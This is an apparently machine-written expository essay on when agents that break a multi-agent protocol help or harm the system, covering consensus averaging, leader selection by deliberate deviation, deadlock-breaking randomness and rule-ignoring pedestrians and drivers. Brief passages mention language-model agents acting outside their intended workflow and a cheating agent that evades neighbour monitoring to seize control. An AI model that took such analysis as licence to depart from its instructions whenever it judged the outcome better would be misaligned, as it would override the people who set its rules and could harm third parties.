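# When Misbehaving Agents Help a Multi-Agent System Reach Its Objective

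## What counts as misbehaviour, and what it means for it to help

A multi-agent system is a group of robots, programs or other decision-makers that act in a shared environment. The University of Maine's *Dealing with “Miscreant Agents”* defines an agent as an entity that perceives the world, decides how to behave and then acts. Examples include warehouse delivery robots, sensors that pool their temperature readings, and language-model programs that book meetings for their owners. Designers usually set a *protocol*, the procedure by which the agents act and exchange information. Many add *norms*, rules about what agents ought to do, which the agents are able to break. Designers also need a *system objective*, a measure of how well the group as a whole performs, such as parcels delivered per hour or the accuracy of the pooled temperature. This objective can differ from what any single agent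 gains.

Engineers mostly treat a broken rule as a fault, with good reason. In *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems*, Brafman and Tennenholtz imagine a warehouse where every robot must return a tool to its storage area after use. A new designer leaves that step out of his robot's program to save time, and the other robots then fail at their tasks. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) describes a similar case with AI agents that schedule meetings. The experimenters replaced one honest agent with one that replied promptly but kept making excuses. The meeting often slipped past the requested week because the task did not specify how many participants were enough to go ahead.

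Shames, Teixeira and colleagues (2012) wrote in *Agents misbehaving in a network* that misbehaviour might be intentional or unintentional, and that it might cause the whole system to fail, improve its performance, or even make it possible to reach an objective. In their example of helpful misbehaviour, a network selects its own leader by making agents misbehave for a while. The general claim is hard to apply because it requires a standard of comparison for "improve" and a rule for what counts as "misbehave". An example with three agents computing an average shows the difficulty.

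### Three agents and an average

In a *consensus protocol*, each agent repeatedly replaces its value with a weighted average of its neighbours' values and usually its own. Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, trace the procedure to mid-century models of opinion in social groups and give an example with three agents in a row. The middle agent sees both others, and the end agents see only the middle one. In each round, every agent moves to the unweighted mean of its own value and the values it sees.

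Suppose the agents hold temperature readings of 0, 3 and 6, and the designer wants all of them to reach the average, 3. After one round they hold 1.5, 3 and 4.5. After two rounds they hold 2.25, 3 and 3.75. The spread halves each round, and the values converge to 3.

Now suppose that the first agent never updates. It stays at 0 while the others move to 3 and 4.5, then to 2.5 and 3.75, and eventually to 0, so the group agrees perfectly but on the wrong number. Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson (2019), in *Opinion Dynamics with Random Actions and a Stubborn Agent*, prove that a single stubborn agent has the same effect in a model where each opinion is a random yes-or-no variable. Pasqualetti, Bicchi and Bullo (2010), in *Consensus Computation in Unreliable Networks*, show that an agent can steer the whole network to any value by holding that value constant, even if it didn't start there. With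 two stubborn agents, one at 0 and one at 6, the middle agent still settles on 3, but the group never agrees.

Whether a stubborn agent, one that never changes its value, does harm depends on the designer's goal. In *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2007) distinguish computing some function of the agents' starting values, such as their average, from only agreeing on a common value. A stubborn agent prevents the group from computing the average, even though the others still reach agreement. When agreement is the only goal, the stubborn agent does no harm, and the paper calls it a leader. A group sometimes needs a leader. In *Distributed Leader Selection without Direct Inter-agent Communication*, Shames, Teixeira and colleagues mention clock synchronisation, where one agent knows the true time and serves as the reference. If that agent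 averaged its time with the others', its clock would become less accurate.

Pasqualetti and colleagues offer a definition of misbehaviour that leaves the objective out altogether. They write the protocol as *x*(*t*+1) = *A x*(*t*), where *x* lists the agents' values and *A* holds the weights, and then add a term for anything the agents do beyond it:

*x*(*t*+1) = *A x*(*t*) + *u*(*t*)

Agent *j* misbehaves if its entry in *u* is nonzero at any time, regardless of its motive or whether it causes damage. *Deviation* extends this idea to norms of every kind and means any behaviour that departs from the protocol or norm in force, whatever its cause or effect.

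Taken literally, the formula has the odd consequence that a broken agent has not misbehaved if it always sends what a working agent would have sent. Suppose the middle agent in the first example crashes at the start and keeps sending 3. A working agent in its place would also have sent 3 in every round, so *u* is zero throughout.

### Measuring the benefit

Let *J* stand for the system objective, scored so that higher is better. The benefit of a deviation is then

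*B* = *J*(with the deviation) − *J*(under full compliance)

and a *beneficial deviation* is one for which *B* is positive. For the three agents, *J* can be minus the mean distance between the values they hold and the true average. Full compliance with readings of 0, 3 and 6 gives a final *J* of 0. The stubborn first agent brings it down to −3, so *B* is −3.

*B* can be positive under this protocol because the protocol does not in general compute the plain average. Proskurnikov and Tempo calculate that the middle agent's starting value counts for 3/7 of the result and each end agent's for 2/7. With readings in the order 0, 3, 6, these weights still give the true average of 3. With the order 0, 6, 3, the compliant group settles on 24/7, about 3.43, although the true average is still 3. If the third agent sticks at 3, all three agents hold exactly 3 after one round, so *B* is 3/7, or about 0.43.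 *B* is the same whether the agent stuck because of a fault or because someone told it to.

That result depends on comparing the deviation with full compliance under this particular protocol. The designer could instead have told each agent to add up its differences from its neighbours and move by a third of the sum, a discrete form of the protocol that Olfati-Saber and colleagues analyse. A compliant group would then have reached 3 from any ordering, so the stuck agent offers no improvement over compliance with this better rule. The objection that helpful deviation only ever exposes a bad rule is based on this second comparison.

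"The best available rule" should mean the best rule that the designer could have fixed beforehand, judged over all the readings that might turn up. Telling the third agent to stand still gives a perfect answer for the readings 0, 6, 3, but nobody could have known to do that without seeing them. If the three readings are independent draws from the same distribution, the typical (root-mean-square) error with an end agent standing still is seven times the error under full compliance, so the deviation would be a bad policy even though it helped in this run.

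Research on selfish agents in networks also uses two standards of comparison. The price of anarchy compares the result of selfish behaviour with the best possible result. The price of malice measures the further loss when some agents try to do damage. According to *When Selfish Meets Evil* (2006), a system can have a small price of anarchy and a large price of malice, or the reverse.

The sign of *B* can also change with time. Take readings of 0, 11 and 7, whose average is 6. After one round, compliant agents hold 5.5, 6 and 9. If the third agent is stuck at 7, the agents hold 5.5, 6 and 7, which is closer to the average, and *B* is about +0.67. But the compliant group eventually settles near 6.71 and the group with the stuck agent at 7, so *B* turns negative in the seventh round and ends up at about −0.29. The stuck agent therefore helps only a designer who has to use the values before then.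 Misbehaviour can also do harm first and help later. Rehák, Pěchouček and Tožička note in *Adversarial Behavior in Multi-Agent Systems* that an agent may leave a local optimum to bring the system to a better state later, and that other agents may take this for hostility because they fail to see the long-term benefit.

*J* also depends on whose losses it includes. Brafman and Tennenholtz add up the agents' payoffs and call a combination of actions efficient if the sum is as large as possible. In their example, two agents that both obey the rule receive 2 each. If one breaks it, that agent receives 10 and the other −10. The deviator gains 8, its partner loses 12, and the total falls from 4 to 0. If the deviator's payoff were 16 instead, the total would rise to 6 and *B* would be positive, but the partner would lose just as much. Brafman and Tennenholtz warn that adding payoffs across agents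 is dangerous. They defend it for their own model because the system repeatedly picks agents at random to meet, so efficient play gives every agent the highest expected reward over time. Few real systems are so symmetrical. The sum may also leave out a *third party*, someone who is affected without having taken part. If delivery robots clear a jam by cutting across a playground, the number of parcels delivered per hour rises whatever the effect on the people there.

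A gain to the deviating agent proves little about the group. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) examines a protocol under which learning agents exchange information about their rewards so that exploiting a neighbour no longer benefits the exploiter. An agent that exploits its neighbour and then ignores requests for this information may gain slightly while the system as a whole does worse. If no agent complies, mutual exploitation becomes a possible equilibrium again.

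### Intention, permission and effect

In everyday talk about misbehaviour, people conflate three things that can vary independently: whether the agent meant to deviate, whether the designer had allowed it, and whether the group gained or lost.

A deviation is *intentional* if the agent chooses it or the designer programs it in, and *unintentional* if it comes from a fault, noise, a mistake or missing information. Researchers draw this line in somewhat different places. For Pasqualetti and colleagues, a faulty agent knows nothing of the network's structure or of other faults, whereas in the worst case a malicious agent knows the structure and the current state and may collude. Rehák and colleagues count a harmful action as intentional if the agent knew of an alternative that would have avoided harming the group with little loss to itself. Both definitions depend on what the agent knows and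 assume that the deviation does harm, so neither covers an agent that deviates on purpose and leaves the group better off.

Brafman and Tennenholtz's warehouse, with its rule that every tool goes back to its storage area, can supply invented examples of all four combinations.

| | The group gains | The group loses |
|---|---|---|
| **The robot means to deviate** | It leaves a wrench at a bench where the next few jobs need one, and saves the other robots the trips. | It drops each tool wherever it finishes, to save its own time, and the other robots have to search. |
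| **The robot deviates by accident** | A faulty map sends it to the wrong rack with a drill. The rack happens to be closer to that day's work. | The same faulty map sends it to a rack that no other robot checks, and a job stalls. |

A robot that deviates for the group's sake may still fail to help it. If the customer cancels the jobs at the bench, the wrench lies there unused while a robot at the far end of the building waits for it. Helping is therefore different from choosing to deviate, and from deviating in order to help.

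Whether an act is permitted is separate from whether it helps. The designer might add a clause under which a tool may stay at a bench if another job there needs it within the hour. Leaving the wrench would then be a *sanctioned deviation*, an exception to the ordinary rule that the designer has allowed in advance. The act would be permitted but not always useful, since robots following the clause will leave tools where nobody needs them when the job schedule is out of date. The misplaced drill, by contrast, helped even though nobody had allowed it. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) documents real cases of such unsanctioned help, in which language-model agents assist each other outside the intended workflow. A supervisor who finds a tool in the wrong place cannot tell from that alone whether leaving it there was permitted or whether it helped, and fault detection in larger systems has the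 same problem.

### When the designer orders the deviation

It is unclear whether a deviation programmed by the designer should count as misbehaviour. Shames and colleagues have described such deviations in different terms. Their 2012 article describes selecting a leader by "forcing the agents to temporarily misbehave". In their paper on leader selection without direct communication, an agent bids for leadership by adding an extra signal to its ordinary control law, which they call a "leader action". Mathematically, this signal is the same kind of thing as the *u* that Pasqualetti and colleagues use to represent faults and attacks, since both are terms added to the normal update.

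One can reasonably say that such an agent is not misbehaving, because it follows its program exactly and the program includes the bid. On this reading, misbehaviour covers only faults, mistakes and agents that go against their instructions. It excludes the leader-selection method and every other exception that a designer has written in.

The alternative is to judge the agent by the ordinary update law. The other agents are in roughly this position, since each uses a model of the network to predict what it should observe, and another agent's bid appears as a gap between prediction and observation, much as a fault would. This usage is more convenient as long as permission is kept separate from effect, because the same formula for *B* then applies to a programmed exception and a lucky breakdown. However, it makes beneficial deviation easy to find, since any rule with a sensible exception clause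 will produce some. Such cases are evidence about the designer's foresight, but they show very little about whether agents that break rules without permission would help the group.

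## Choosing a leader by making agents misbehave on purpose

A group of robots may need one member to set the heading for the rest, even if it matters little which one. Designers usually name the leader in advance or let the agents elect one by passing messages. In FLOODMAX, a standard election algorithm, each agent keeps forwarding the largest identity number it has received, and after enough rounds the agent with the largest number becomes the leader. In their 2010 conference paper, Shames and colleagues wanted a method for agents that have no assigned leader and can only watch their neighbours, not send messages. They were inspired by animal groups, whose members, they argue, recognise a leader by observing one another's behaviour.

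In this method, an agent bids for leadership by temporarily departing from the ordinary control law. The other agents recognize the bid when they detect that the group is moving in a way the law doesn't account for.

### The bid and how the others notice it

Each agent *i* has a value *x*ᵢ, such as its position along a line, and controls how fast that value changes. The ordinary law is *ẋ*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ(*x*), where the dot stands for rate of change and *R*ᵢ usually depends only on the agent's neighbours. In the continuous form of the consensus protocol, *R*ᵢ adds up the differences between the neighbours' values and the agent's own. An agent bids by adding an input of its own:

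*ẋ*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ(*x*) + ψᵢ ℓᵢ(*t*)

The input ℓᵢ is zero until the agent's turn comes, then follows a function *f*ᵢ(*t*), which the paper calls the agent's leader signature. The switch ψᵢ is 1 while the agent may bid and 0 once it has dropped out. The method assumes that every signature stays below a fixed size and that no two agents have the same one. In the paper's simulations, agent *i* uses 40*i* sin(2*it*), so agent 5 adds 200 sin(10*t*) and agent 8 adds 320 sin(16*t*).

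To notice a bid, an agent needs to know what the group would have done without it, so every agent runs a simulation of the whole group, which control engineers call an observer. The simulation includes the control law, the map of who can see whom, and the agent's own bid if it is making one, but no bids from other agents. The agent keeps correcting the simulation to bring it closer to what it sees its neighbours do.

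For the plain consensus protocol, *ẋ* = −*Lx*, the kind of observer that Shames and colleagues use leads to a simple equation for the error *e*ᵢ, the true values minus agent *i*'s estimates:

*ė*ᵢ = −(*L* + κ *C*ᵢᵀ*C*ᵢ) *e*ᵢ + *E*ᵢ

The matrix *L* describes the network, *C*ᵢ picks out the neighbours that agent *i* can see, κ sets how strongly the agent corrects its estimates, and *E*ᵢ contains everyone else's bids. If nobody else bids, *E*ᵢ is zero and the error decays exponentially. The paper proves the same for a more complicated law, *ẋ* = −*Lx* − β sgn(*Lx*), in which each agent also pushes its value towards its neighbours' values with a fixed strength β. If another agent bids, *E*ᵢ keeps the error from decaying away. The agent sees part of this error as a gap between its neighbours' predicted and actual values. Shames and colleagues call this gap, *r*ᵢ = *C*ᵢ*e*ᵢ, the residual, a term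 borrowed from fault detection.

Suppose the agents in the earlier row of three are numbered 1 to 3, with agent 2 in the middle. Agent *i*'s signature is a steady push of strength *i*, and κ is 1. When agent 1 bids, it pushes with strength 1. Agent 3 can't see agent 1, but agent 1 drags agent 2 along, so agent 2 ends up 1 unit away from where agent 3's simulation puts it. An end agent's residual always settles at the total push that its simulation leaves out, divided by κ. Greater distance along the row delays the signal but doesn't reduce its final strength.

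The residual shows that an agent is bidding. The algorithm uses only the residual's size, so a losing agent learns that the group has a leader but not which agent it is. Followers under the consensus protocol don't need to know, because the leader's movements reach them through their neighbours.

### What happens when several agents bid at once

Shames and colleagues call their agents "greedy" because each one tries to become the leader. They also call them "reasonable" because an agent gives up for good if another bids first, and if several bid at once, each stops for a random time before possibly trying again.

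The algorithm divides time into slots of length 2*T*. The designer chooses *T* long enough for a bid to show up in every agent's residual, and for the residual to fade after the bid stops. The first half of each slot lets old disturbances settle, and the second half is for measurement. A long row of agents with the bidder at one end needs the largest *T*, because the movement has to pass through every agent to reach the other end.

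At the start each agent draws a whole number from 1 to *N* at random and waits that many slots before bidding. At the end of each slot it averages the size of its residual over the last *T* seconds and compares the result with a threshold δ:

- If the agent has not yet bid and the average is above δ, another agent got there first. It sets ψᵢ to 0 and never bids again.
- If it has been bidding during the slot and the average is above δ, it has collided with another bidder. It stops, draws a new wait and goes through the procedure again.
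- If it has been bidding and the average is below δ, no one else is bidding. It becomes the leader, and its program ends.

The paper's pseudocode applies the collision test to the *T* seconds before the bid began. This looks like a misprint, because in the accompanying text, the agent checks at the end of the slot in which it bid.

The procedure resembles Slotted ALOHA, a method for sharing a data channel. Stations send packets at the start of fixed time slots, and stations whose packets collide wait a random number of slots before resending. But in leader selection, the first successful bid permanently silences all the other agents.

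### One run with three agents

Suppose *N* is 3, δ is 0.5, agents 1 and 3 each draw a wait of one slot, and agent 2 draws a wait of three. During the first slot, every agent follows the ordinary law and every residual decays to zero.

In the next slot, agents 1 and 3 bid together. Agent 2 sees agent 1 settle 1.5 units ahead of its prediction and agent 3 settle 2.5 ahead, so it drops out. Agent 1 has allowed for its own push but not for agent 3's, and its residual settles at 3. Agent 3's residual settles at 1. Both residuals are above the threshold, so both agents stop and draw again.

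This time agent 3 draws one and agent 1 draws two. Agent 3 bids alone in the following slot. Just before its turn, agent 1 finds a residual of 3 and drops out. Agent 3 finds no residual and becomes the leader, 6*T* after the start. In the paper's simulation, with ten agents, *T* = 2 seconds and *N* = 5, agents 5 and 8 collide in the same way. The other eight drop out, and agent 8 later wins by bidding alone.

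With three agents drawing from 1 to 3, the 27 equally likely draws fall into three groups.

| First draw | Probability | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| One agent has the shortest wait | 5/9 | It becomes the leader. |
| Two agents tie for the shortest | 3/9 | The third drops out and the two draw again. |
| All three tie | 1/9 | All three draw again. |

Two tied agents settle the matter on their next draw with probability 2/3. Write *S*₂ and *S*₃ for the average number of slots from a draw to the end of the winning bid, leaving out the quiet slot at the very start. The shorter of two waits is 14/9 slots on average, and the shortest of three is 4/3, so

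*S*₂ = 14/9 + *S*₂/3, which gives *S*₂ = 7/3

*S*₃ = 4/3 + *S*₂/3 + *S*₃/9, which gives *S*₃ = 19/8

The group therefore needs 2.375 slots on average after the quiet one, or 6.75*T* in all. By symmetry, each agent becomes leader a third of the time. For designers who prefer a well-connected leader, Shames and colleagues suggest shortening the waits of agents with many neighbours. For example, agent *i* could draw from 1 to 1 + ⌈*N*/deg(*i*)⌉, where deg(*i*) is its number of neighbours. In the row of three, this raises the middle agent's chance from 33 to about 49 per cent.

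### Why selection ends

For the general case the paper counts how many agents are still in the running and treats this number as a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on the present one. It assumes that each remaining agent bids in a given slot with probability *p* = 1/*N*. If *j* of the *i* remaining agents bid, the others drop out, so for *j* between 1 and *i* − 1 the chance of going from *i* to *j* is

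*p*(*i*, *j*) = C(*i*, *j*) *p*ʲ (1 − *p*)ⁱ⁻ʲ

where C(*i*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* agents out of *i*. If none of them bids, or all of them do, the number stays the same. The chain stops at 1. Let *Q* be the matrix of probabilities for moves among the states above 1. The average number of slots from each starting state is then (*I* − *Q*)⁻¹**1**, where **1** is a column of ones. This is finite, because from every state there is some chance of going straight to a single bidder. The probability that selection is still going on shrinks towards zero as the slots pass.

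The chain only approximates the algorithm, because an agent that draws a wait from 1 to *N* is certain to bid within *N* slots unless another agent bids first. The approximation is close for three agents, giving 2.25 slots when the exact figure is 2.375. For ten agents with *N* = 10, the paper reports an average of 25 steps, but its equations give about 3.6. The proof that the average is finite doesn't depend on the reported average, but it requires *N* to be at least 2, because with *N* = 1 every agent bids in every slot and they collide forever.

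Choosing a leader takes a finite number of rounds on average, but no fixed number of rounds guarantees a result. For example, two tied agents drawing from 1 to 3 will tie five more times in a row about once in 243 cases. A group that must have a leader by a fixed time has to allow for such delays.

Fixed waits could replace the random ones. If the designer can give every agent its own signature, the designer can also number the agents and tell agent *i* to wait *i* slots. The lowest-numbered agent able to lead would then win without any collisions. However, this would fix the ranking in advance, which is close to the assignment of roles that Shames and colleagues set out to avoid, and it would cause a long delay if the low-numbered agents were unable to lead. Agent 1 would still have to depart from the ordinary law to show the others that it was present and able to lead.

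### Why a deviation can carry a message

A bid has meaning only relative to expected behavior. In the example, agent 3 sees only that agent 2 is 1 unit away from its position in a simulation where everyone else complies. This difference, the residual, is informative because it would have been zero if agent 2 had complied.

Suppose other agents bid in half of all slots, and a bid always pushes the residual above δ. If nothing else does, an agent that finds a high residual can be certain of a bid. If gusts of wind or slipping wheels also push the residual above δ in one in ten of the slots without a bid, the probability of a bid falls to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 91 per cent. If they do so in every slot without a bid, the probability is 50 per cent, the same as before the agent checked the residual. The more often agents stray from the law for other reasons, the less other agents can learn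 from a deliberate departure.

A designer can raise δ above the level of ordinary disturbance, but then the bids must be larger too, and a bid pushes the group off course for as long as it lasts. In the paper's simulation, the bid 40*i* sin(2*it*) acting alone would swing an agent 20 units either side of its midpoint, in a formation only a few tens of units across. The group therefore does its ordinary job worse during selection, but afterwards it benefits from having a leader, which it would never have had if every agent had followed the ordinary law.

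Agents can also announce themselves without disturbing their work. *Distributed Omniscient Observers for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) simulates a group modelled on sheepdogs, in which leaders use an "identity input" to raise an "identity state", both separate from those used for their work. Each follower estimates this state for all the other agents and learns who the leaders are by treating any agent above a threshold as a candidate. However, the leaders in this example have their role from the start, and the designer has to add a variable to identify them, whereas Shames and colleagues need only the movements that the agents already watch.

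### A fault or a cheat during selection

The method assumes that every agent runs the same program honestly, knows the network and the control law, and gives up when the program requires it. The agents' clocks must also agree, at least roughly, because their slots must begin together, which is awkward when the group wants a leader in order to synchronise its clocks. The method also assumes that every unexplained movement during selection is a bid, which is false when a real fault causes the movement.

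Suppose agent 1's motor jams in the first, quiet slot and pushes with strength 1. Agents 2 and 3 find residuals above 0.5 and drop out. Agent 1's simulation doesn't account for the jam, so agent 1 also finds a residual of 1, treats it as another agent's bid, and drops out. No agent is left to lead, and repairing the motor doesn't help because the program never sets ψᵢ back to 1. A gust that lasts a single slot can have the same effect.

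An agent that stops moving causes a different problem. Suppose the three agents have already agreed on a value when agent 1 freezes. The others can't detect this, because a working agent would also be standing still. When agent 3 bids, agent 2 drops out as it should. Agent 3 predicts that agent 1 will drift along with the group, but agent 1 stays put and holds agent 2 back. Agent 3's residual therefore settles at 3, the same size that a rival pushing with strength 3 would produce. Agent 3 registers a collision, waits and tries again with the same result. The group has no leader for as long as agent 1 stays frozen, so the finite average no longer applies.

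Errors in the opposite direction produce two leaders. If agent 1 misses agent 3's winning bid, and agent 3 stops signalling once it has won, agent 1 can later bid, detect no rival and declare itself leader too. If the two leaders then hold different values, the group never agrees, as happened with two stubborn agents.

A dishonest agent can win every time by ignoring the random draw and always waiting one slot. No honest agent can bid earlier. If an honest agent ties with the cheat, it must draw again while the cheat bids in the next slot, so the cheat eventually bids alone. In the group of three, this raises the cheat's chance of winning from one third to certainty. The others can't detect the cheating from a single run, because an honest agent draws a wait of one slot a third of the time.

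With one cheat among three agents, selection takes 1.875 slots on average after the quiet slot, compared with 2.375 when all are honest. The cheat helps the group if speed is the objective and any leader will do. It does harm if the leader's intentions matter, because the group has handed control to an agent that can steer it to any value, as Pasqualetti and colleagues showed for a single misbehaving agent. Cheating speeds up selection only because the other agents still draw at random. If two agents cheat in the same way, they collide in every slot and no one ever wins.

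An agent that wants to stop the group from having a leader can do so even more easily. It can push whenever another agent bids, which makes every bid look like a collision. It can also win the selection and then do nothing, and no other agent can take over because the rest have dropped out for good.

The 2010 paper doesn't analyse faults, noise or dishonesty during selection. It mentions only that a group might replace a "dysfunctional" leader by letting the old leader's neighbours bid. This needs care, because if the old leader is still moving erratically, its neighbours will mistake the movement for a rival bid and drop out. Some other election methods do deal with dishonest participants. *Attack resistant Leader Election in Social Overlay Networks* considers a single attacker that inserts many false members into a peer-to-peer network, and its remedy combines voting with timestamps and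 cryptographic signatures. All three need a message channel, which Shames and colleagues' agents lack.

In their 2012 article, Shames and colleagues also describe how agents can monitor their neighbours for misbehaviour. Such a monitor can't run unchanged during leader selection, because every honest bid departs from the ordinary law and would set it off. The agents could compare any unexplained movement with a list of known signatures, since a jammed motor would rarely produce 40*i* sin(2*it*) by chance. This would catch many accidental faults, but not the cheat that always waits one slot, because that agent bids with a genuine signature.

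## How irregular behaviour breaks up jams and deadlocks

Two agents that always wait one slot before bidding for leadership will collide forever, but they soon stop colliding if each waits a random number of slots. In other tasks too, agents that all follow one rule can get stuck in a bad arrangement, because each is already doing the best it can with what it sees. An agent that breaks the rule can undo that arrangement, but this helps only if the agent doesn't then disrupt the better one that follows.

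Jones, Pauls and Fu (2021), in *Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents*, give the smallest example of such a deadlock. Six agents must each choose red or blue so that no two neighbours match. Agents C and D are neighbours, and each also has two outer neighbours, which have no other neighbours. The agents take turns, and an ordinary "greedy" agent picks the colour that clashes with the fewest neighbours. Suppose C and D are both red and the four outer agents are blue. C clashes with D, but turning blue would make it clash with its two outer neighbours, so it stays red. D stays red for the same reason, and the outer agents stay blue because they have no clashes. Jones and colleagues worked through every combination of starting colours and turn order, and found that six greedy agents end in this deadlock with probability 29/120, or about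 24 per cent.

If one of C's outer neighbours turns red by mistake, the number of clashes rises from one to two. If C moves next, it sees two red neighbours and one blue, so it turns blue. Its other outer neighbour then turns red to avoid matching C, and no clashes remain. If *J* is minus the number of clashes, the benefit of the mistake is −1 at first and +1 in the end. The mistake achieves nothing if the outer agent moves again before C, because it will turn back to blue. The group may need several mistakes before one works.

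### Pedestrians on a two-way road

Baek, Minnhagen and colleagues (2009), in *Flow improvement caused by agents who ignore traffic rules*, found that rule-breakers can also prevent jams in a simulated crowd. The road is a grid of cells, either 50 wide and 200 long or 100 wide and 400 long, with walls along both sides. An agent that walks off one end reappears at the other. Each cell holds at most one agent. Agents start in random cells, half heading up the road and half heading down. The density is the share of cells that hold an agent, so at a density of 0.2 the larger road holds 8,000 agents.

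An agent moves forward if the cell ahead is free. Otherwise it tries to step to one side, then to the other, and stays where it is if both are full. Rule-followers always try the right first, while rule-ignorers try each side first half the time. Eventually, either nobody can move forward or the agents have sorted themselves into one-way columns and no longer block each other.

For each density and each share of followers, Baek and colleagues ran 1,000 random starts and measured the flow, which is the fraction of agents moving forward. Since each run ends in either a complete jam or free movement, a flow of 0.7 means roughly 700 of the 1,000 starts ended in free movement. Flow drops sharply above a critical density, which is lower on larger roads because they have more places for a jam to start.

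At a given density, a crowd of only followers is less likely to jam than a crowd of only ignorers, but some mixed crowds are less likely to jam than either. On the larger road, a crowd with 60 per cent followers had a higher capacity than one with 90 per cent.

Single encounters can't account for this. Two agents that meet head-on get past each other if both step to their own right or both to their own left. Two followers always manage it, and any pair that includes an ignorer manages it half the time. If *p* is the share of followers, the chance that two randomly chosen agents pass is

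*p*² + (1 − *p*²)/2 = (1 + *p*²)/2

This is 90.5 per cent when *p* is 0.9 and 68 per cent when *p* is 0.6. Every extra ignorer makes the average encounter worse. Baek and colleagues conclude from the same two-player game that if members of a population copy the more successful ones, everyone ends up keeping to one side. The advantage of a mixed crowd must therefore come from patterns that involve many agents.

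Followers heading up the road drift towards its right-hand side, and those heading down drift towards the opposite side. From a random start, the two groups have to cross in the middle, where they form long, narrow trains. Jams start in these crowded places. Ignorers don't drift, so they stay in the middle for longer, push the followers out sooner and break up the trains, which spreads the crowd more evenly. Many ignorers end up walking on the wrong side of the road, against the main stream. Baek and colleagues rejected another explanation, that followers cause jams by crowding along the walls and wasting the rest of the road, because followers that never pause form lanes anywhere across the width, and mixed crowds still do better.

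Accounts of the best share of ignorers differ. The paper's abstract says jamming is least likely with "a small fraction" of ignorers. ABC News' *Traffic Jam Solution* (2009) reported that traffic flowed best when about 60 per cent of pedestrians obeyed, which would make the best share of ignorers about 40 per cent. The paper gives no single best share and uses 60 per cent only as an example that beats 90 per cent on the larger road. Mixing the two groups helped less on the smaller road, and a change to the stepping rule changed the best share, so neither figure is likely to hold for crowds in general.

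### Whether everyone could deviate a little instead

A designer might prefer every agent to bend the rule slightly instead of having some ignore it altogether. Baek and colleagues didn't test this design, in which everyone steps right with the same in-between probability. In a single encounter, both designs give the same chance of passing. If everyone steps right 80 per cent of the time, two agents pass with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, the same as in a crowd with 60 per cent followers. Any difference would have to come from the larger patterns. In the mixed crowd, the ignorers linger in the middle and break up trains. In the uniform crowd, every agent would drift slowly to its right, so trains might form more slowly but have no ignorers to break them up.

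The closest test was a variant in which followers obeyed the rule only while on the wrong side of the road and otherwise stepped at random. Mixed crowds still did best, with an even lower share of followers than before. Loosening the rule for all followers therefore didn't remove the need for ignorers.

Other systems work well when every agent behaves a little irregularly. *Noise-enabled goal attainment in crowded collectives* (Liu, Werfel and colleagues, 2025) simulates robots that travel to random destinations in a square arena. A robot stops moving forward when it senses another within a 120-degree cone ahead, but it can still turn. At each step it picks a random heading from a bell curve centred on the direction of its goal, and the width of the curve, σ, is the same for every robot.

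When the noise level σ is zero, the robots head straight for their goals and soon get stuck in small clusters. A little noise breaks up these clusters, but the robots then gather in one large jam that holds nearly all of them. This jam dissolves only when σ is above a critical value. The robots reach the most goals when σ is just above that value, and more noise only lengthens their journeys. Experiments with small wheeled robots showed the same behaviour.

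Two of the paper's formulas show why an intermediate amount of noise works best. Noise makes a path longer than a straight one by a factor of *e*^(σ²/2), but it also shortens jams. A jam of two robots lasts until at least one of them turns more than 60 degrees from its goal. If each robot's random heading stays within 60 degrees of its goal with probability *h*, this takes 1/(1 − *h*²) steps on average.

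| σ (radians) | Path length, relative to a straight line | Average steps to clear a two-robot jam |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.13 | 14 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 7.39 | 1.2 |

Raising the noise level σ from 0.5 to 1 saves about twelve steps per jam and makes the path about 50% longer, while raising it from 1 to 2 saves less than one step and makes the path more than four times as long. The robots also need more noise when the arena is more crowded. For an arena 20 times as wide as a robot's sensing range, the paper's approximation gives a critical σ of about 0.8 for 16 robots, 1.0 for 32 and 1.45 for 64. Liu and colleagues note that the approximation tends to overestimate the critical σ.

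The designer builds this noise into every robot, so it is a sanctioned deviation from the straight-line rule, or simply a better rule. A central planner that knows every robot's position and goal could in principle route them all without noise, but finding the fastest set of routes is computationally very hard. Liu and colleagues report that simply having each robot react to what it senses works well up to moderate crowding and takes far less computation than the planner they tested.

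Jones and colleagues compared a few very random agents with many slightly random ones. In networks of 50 agents with two neighbours each on average, the groups did best when a large share of agents occasionally chose at random. When agents had 20 neighbours on average, randomness hindered the groups because, Jones and colleagues explain, agents with more neighbours make better-informed choices. In networks of 500 agents with two neighbours each, no combination of the number of random agents and their degree of randomness worked well within 10,000 rounds.

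### Drivers, junctions and collisions

In their pedestrian study, Baek and colleagues distinguished pedestrian jams from car jams. Pedestrians jam because they run into people coming the other way, whereas cars can jam in a single direction because drivers take time to react. ABC News nevertheless presented the study as good news about drivers who cut others off.

Abramson, Semeshenko and Iglesias (2013), in *Cooperation and Defection at the Crossroads*, simulated cars at a crossing of two one-way streets without traffic lights, where drivers must give way to cars coming from the right. Compliant drivers slow down as they approach and yield when they have to. The others ignore the rule, although they won't drive into a car already in the crossing. If two of these drivers enter at the same moment, they crash, and both cars stay in the crossing for one extra time step while traffic builds up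 behind them.

At low and medium densities, total flow was highest when only some drivers complied. According to the paper's conclusions, the peak at intermediate densities came when about half did. With cars filling 70 per cent of the road, flow was highest when nobody complied. In heavy traffic there is nearly always another car coming from the right, so strict obedience can bring the street that must give way to a standstill. These results contradict the paper's abstract, which states that compliance maximises flow.

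At every density, crashes fell as more drivers complied, and reached zero when all of them did. In the model, a crash causes only a short delay, but a designer could define *J* as flow minus a penalty for each crash. A large enough penalty would make full compliance the best policy again at any density where ignoring the rule causes crashes. Crashes were most frequent in light traffic, where cars move fast, and rare in very dense traffic, so the case for ignoring the rule is strongest in slow, heavy traffic. Even there, Abramson and colleagues recommend a different rule, under which the two streets take turns.

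Few of these models record crashes. In Baek and colleagues' grid, crashes can't happen because two agents never occupy the same cell. A deviation that raises flow in such a model could still injure people on a real road.

Even when speed is the only measure, whether rule-breaking helps can depend on how heavy the traffic is. *Effect of violating the traffic light rule* (2012) describes a simulation of drivers on a grid of crossing streets, some of whom ignore the lights. These violators raised the average speed while traffic was flowing freely, but they also caused jams to begin at a lower density. A designer who tested only light traffic would miss this second effect.

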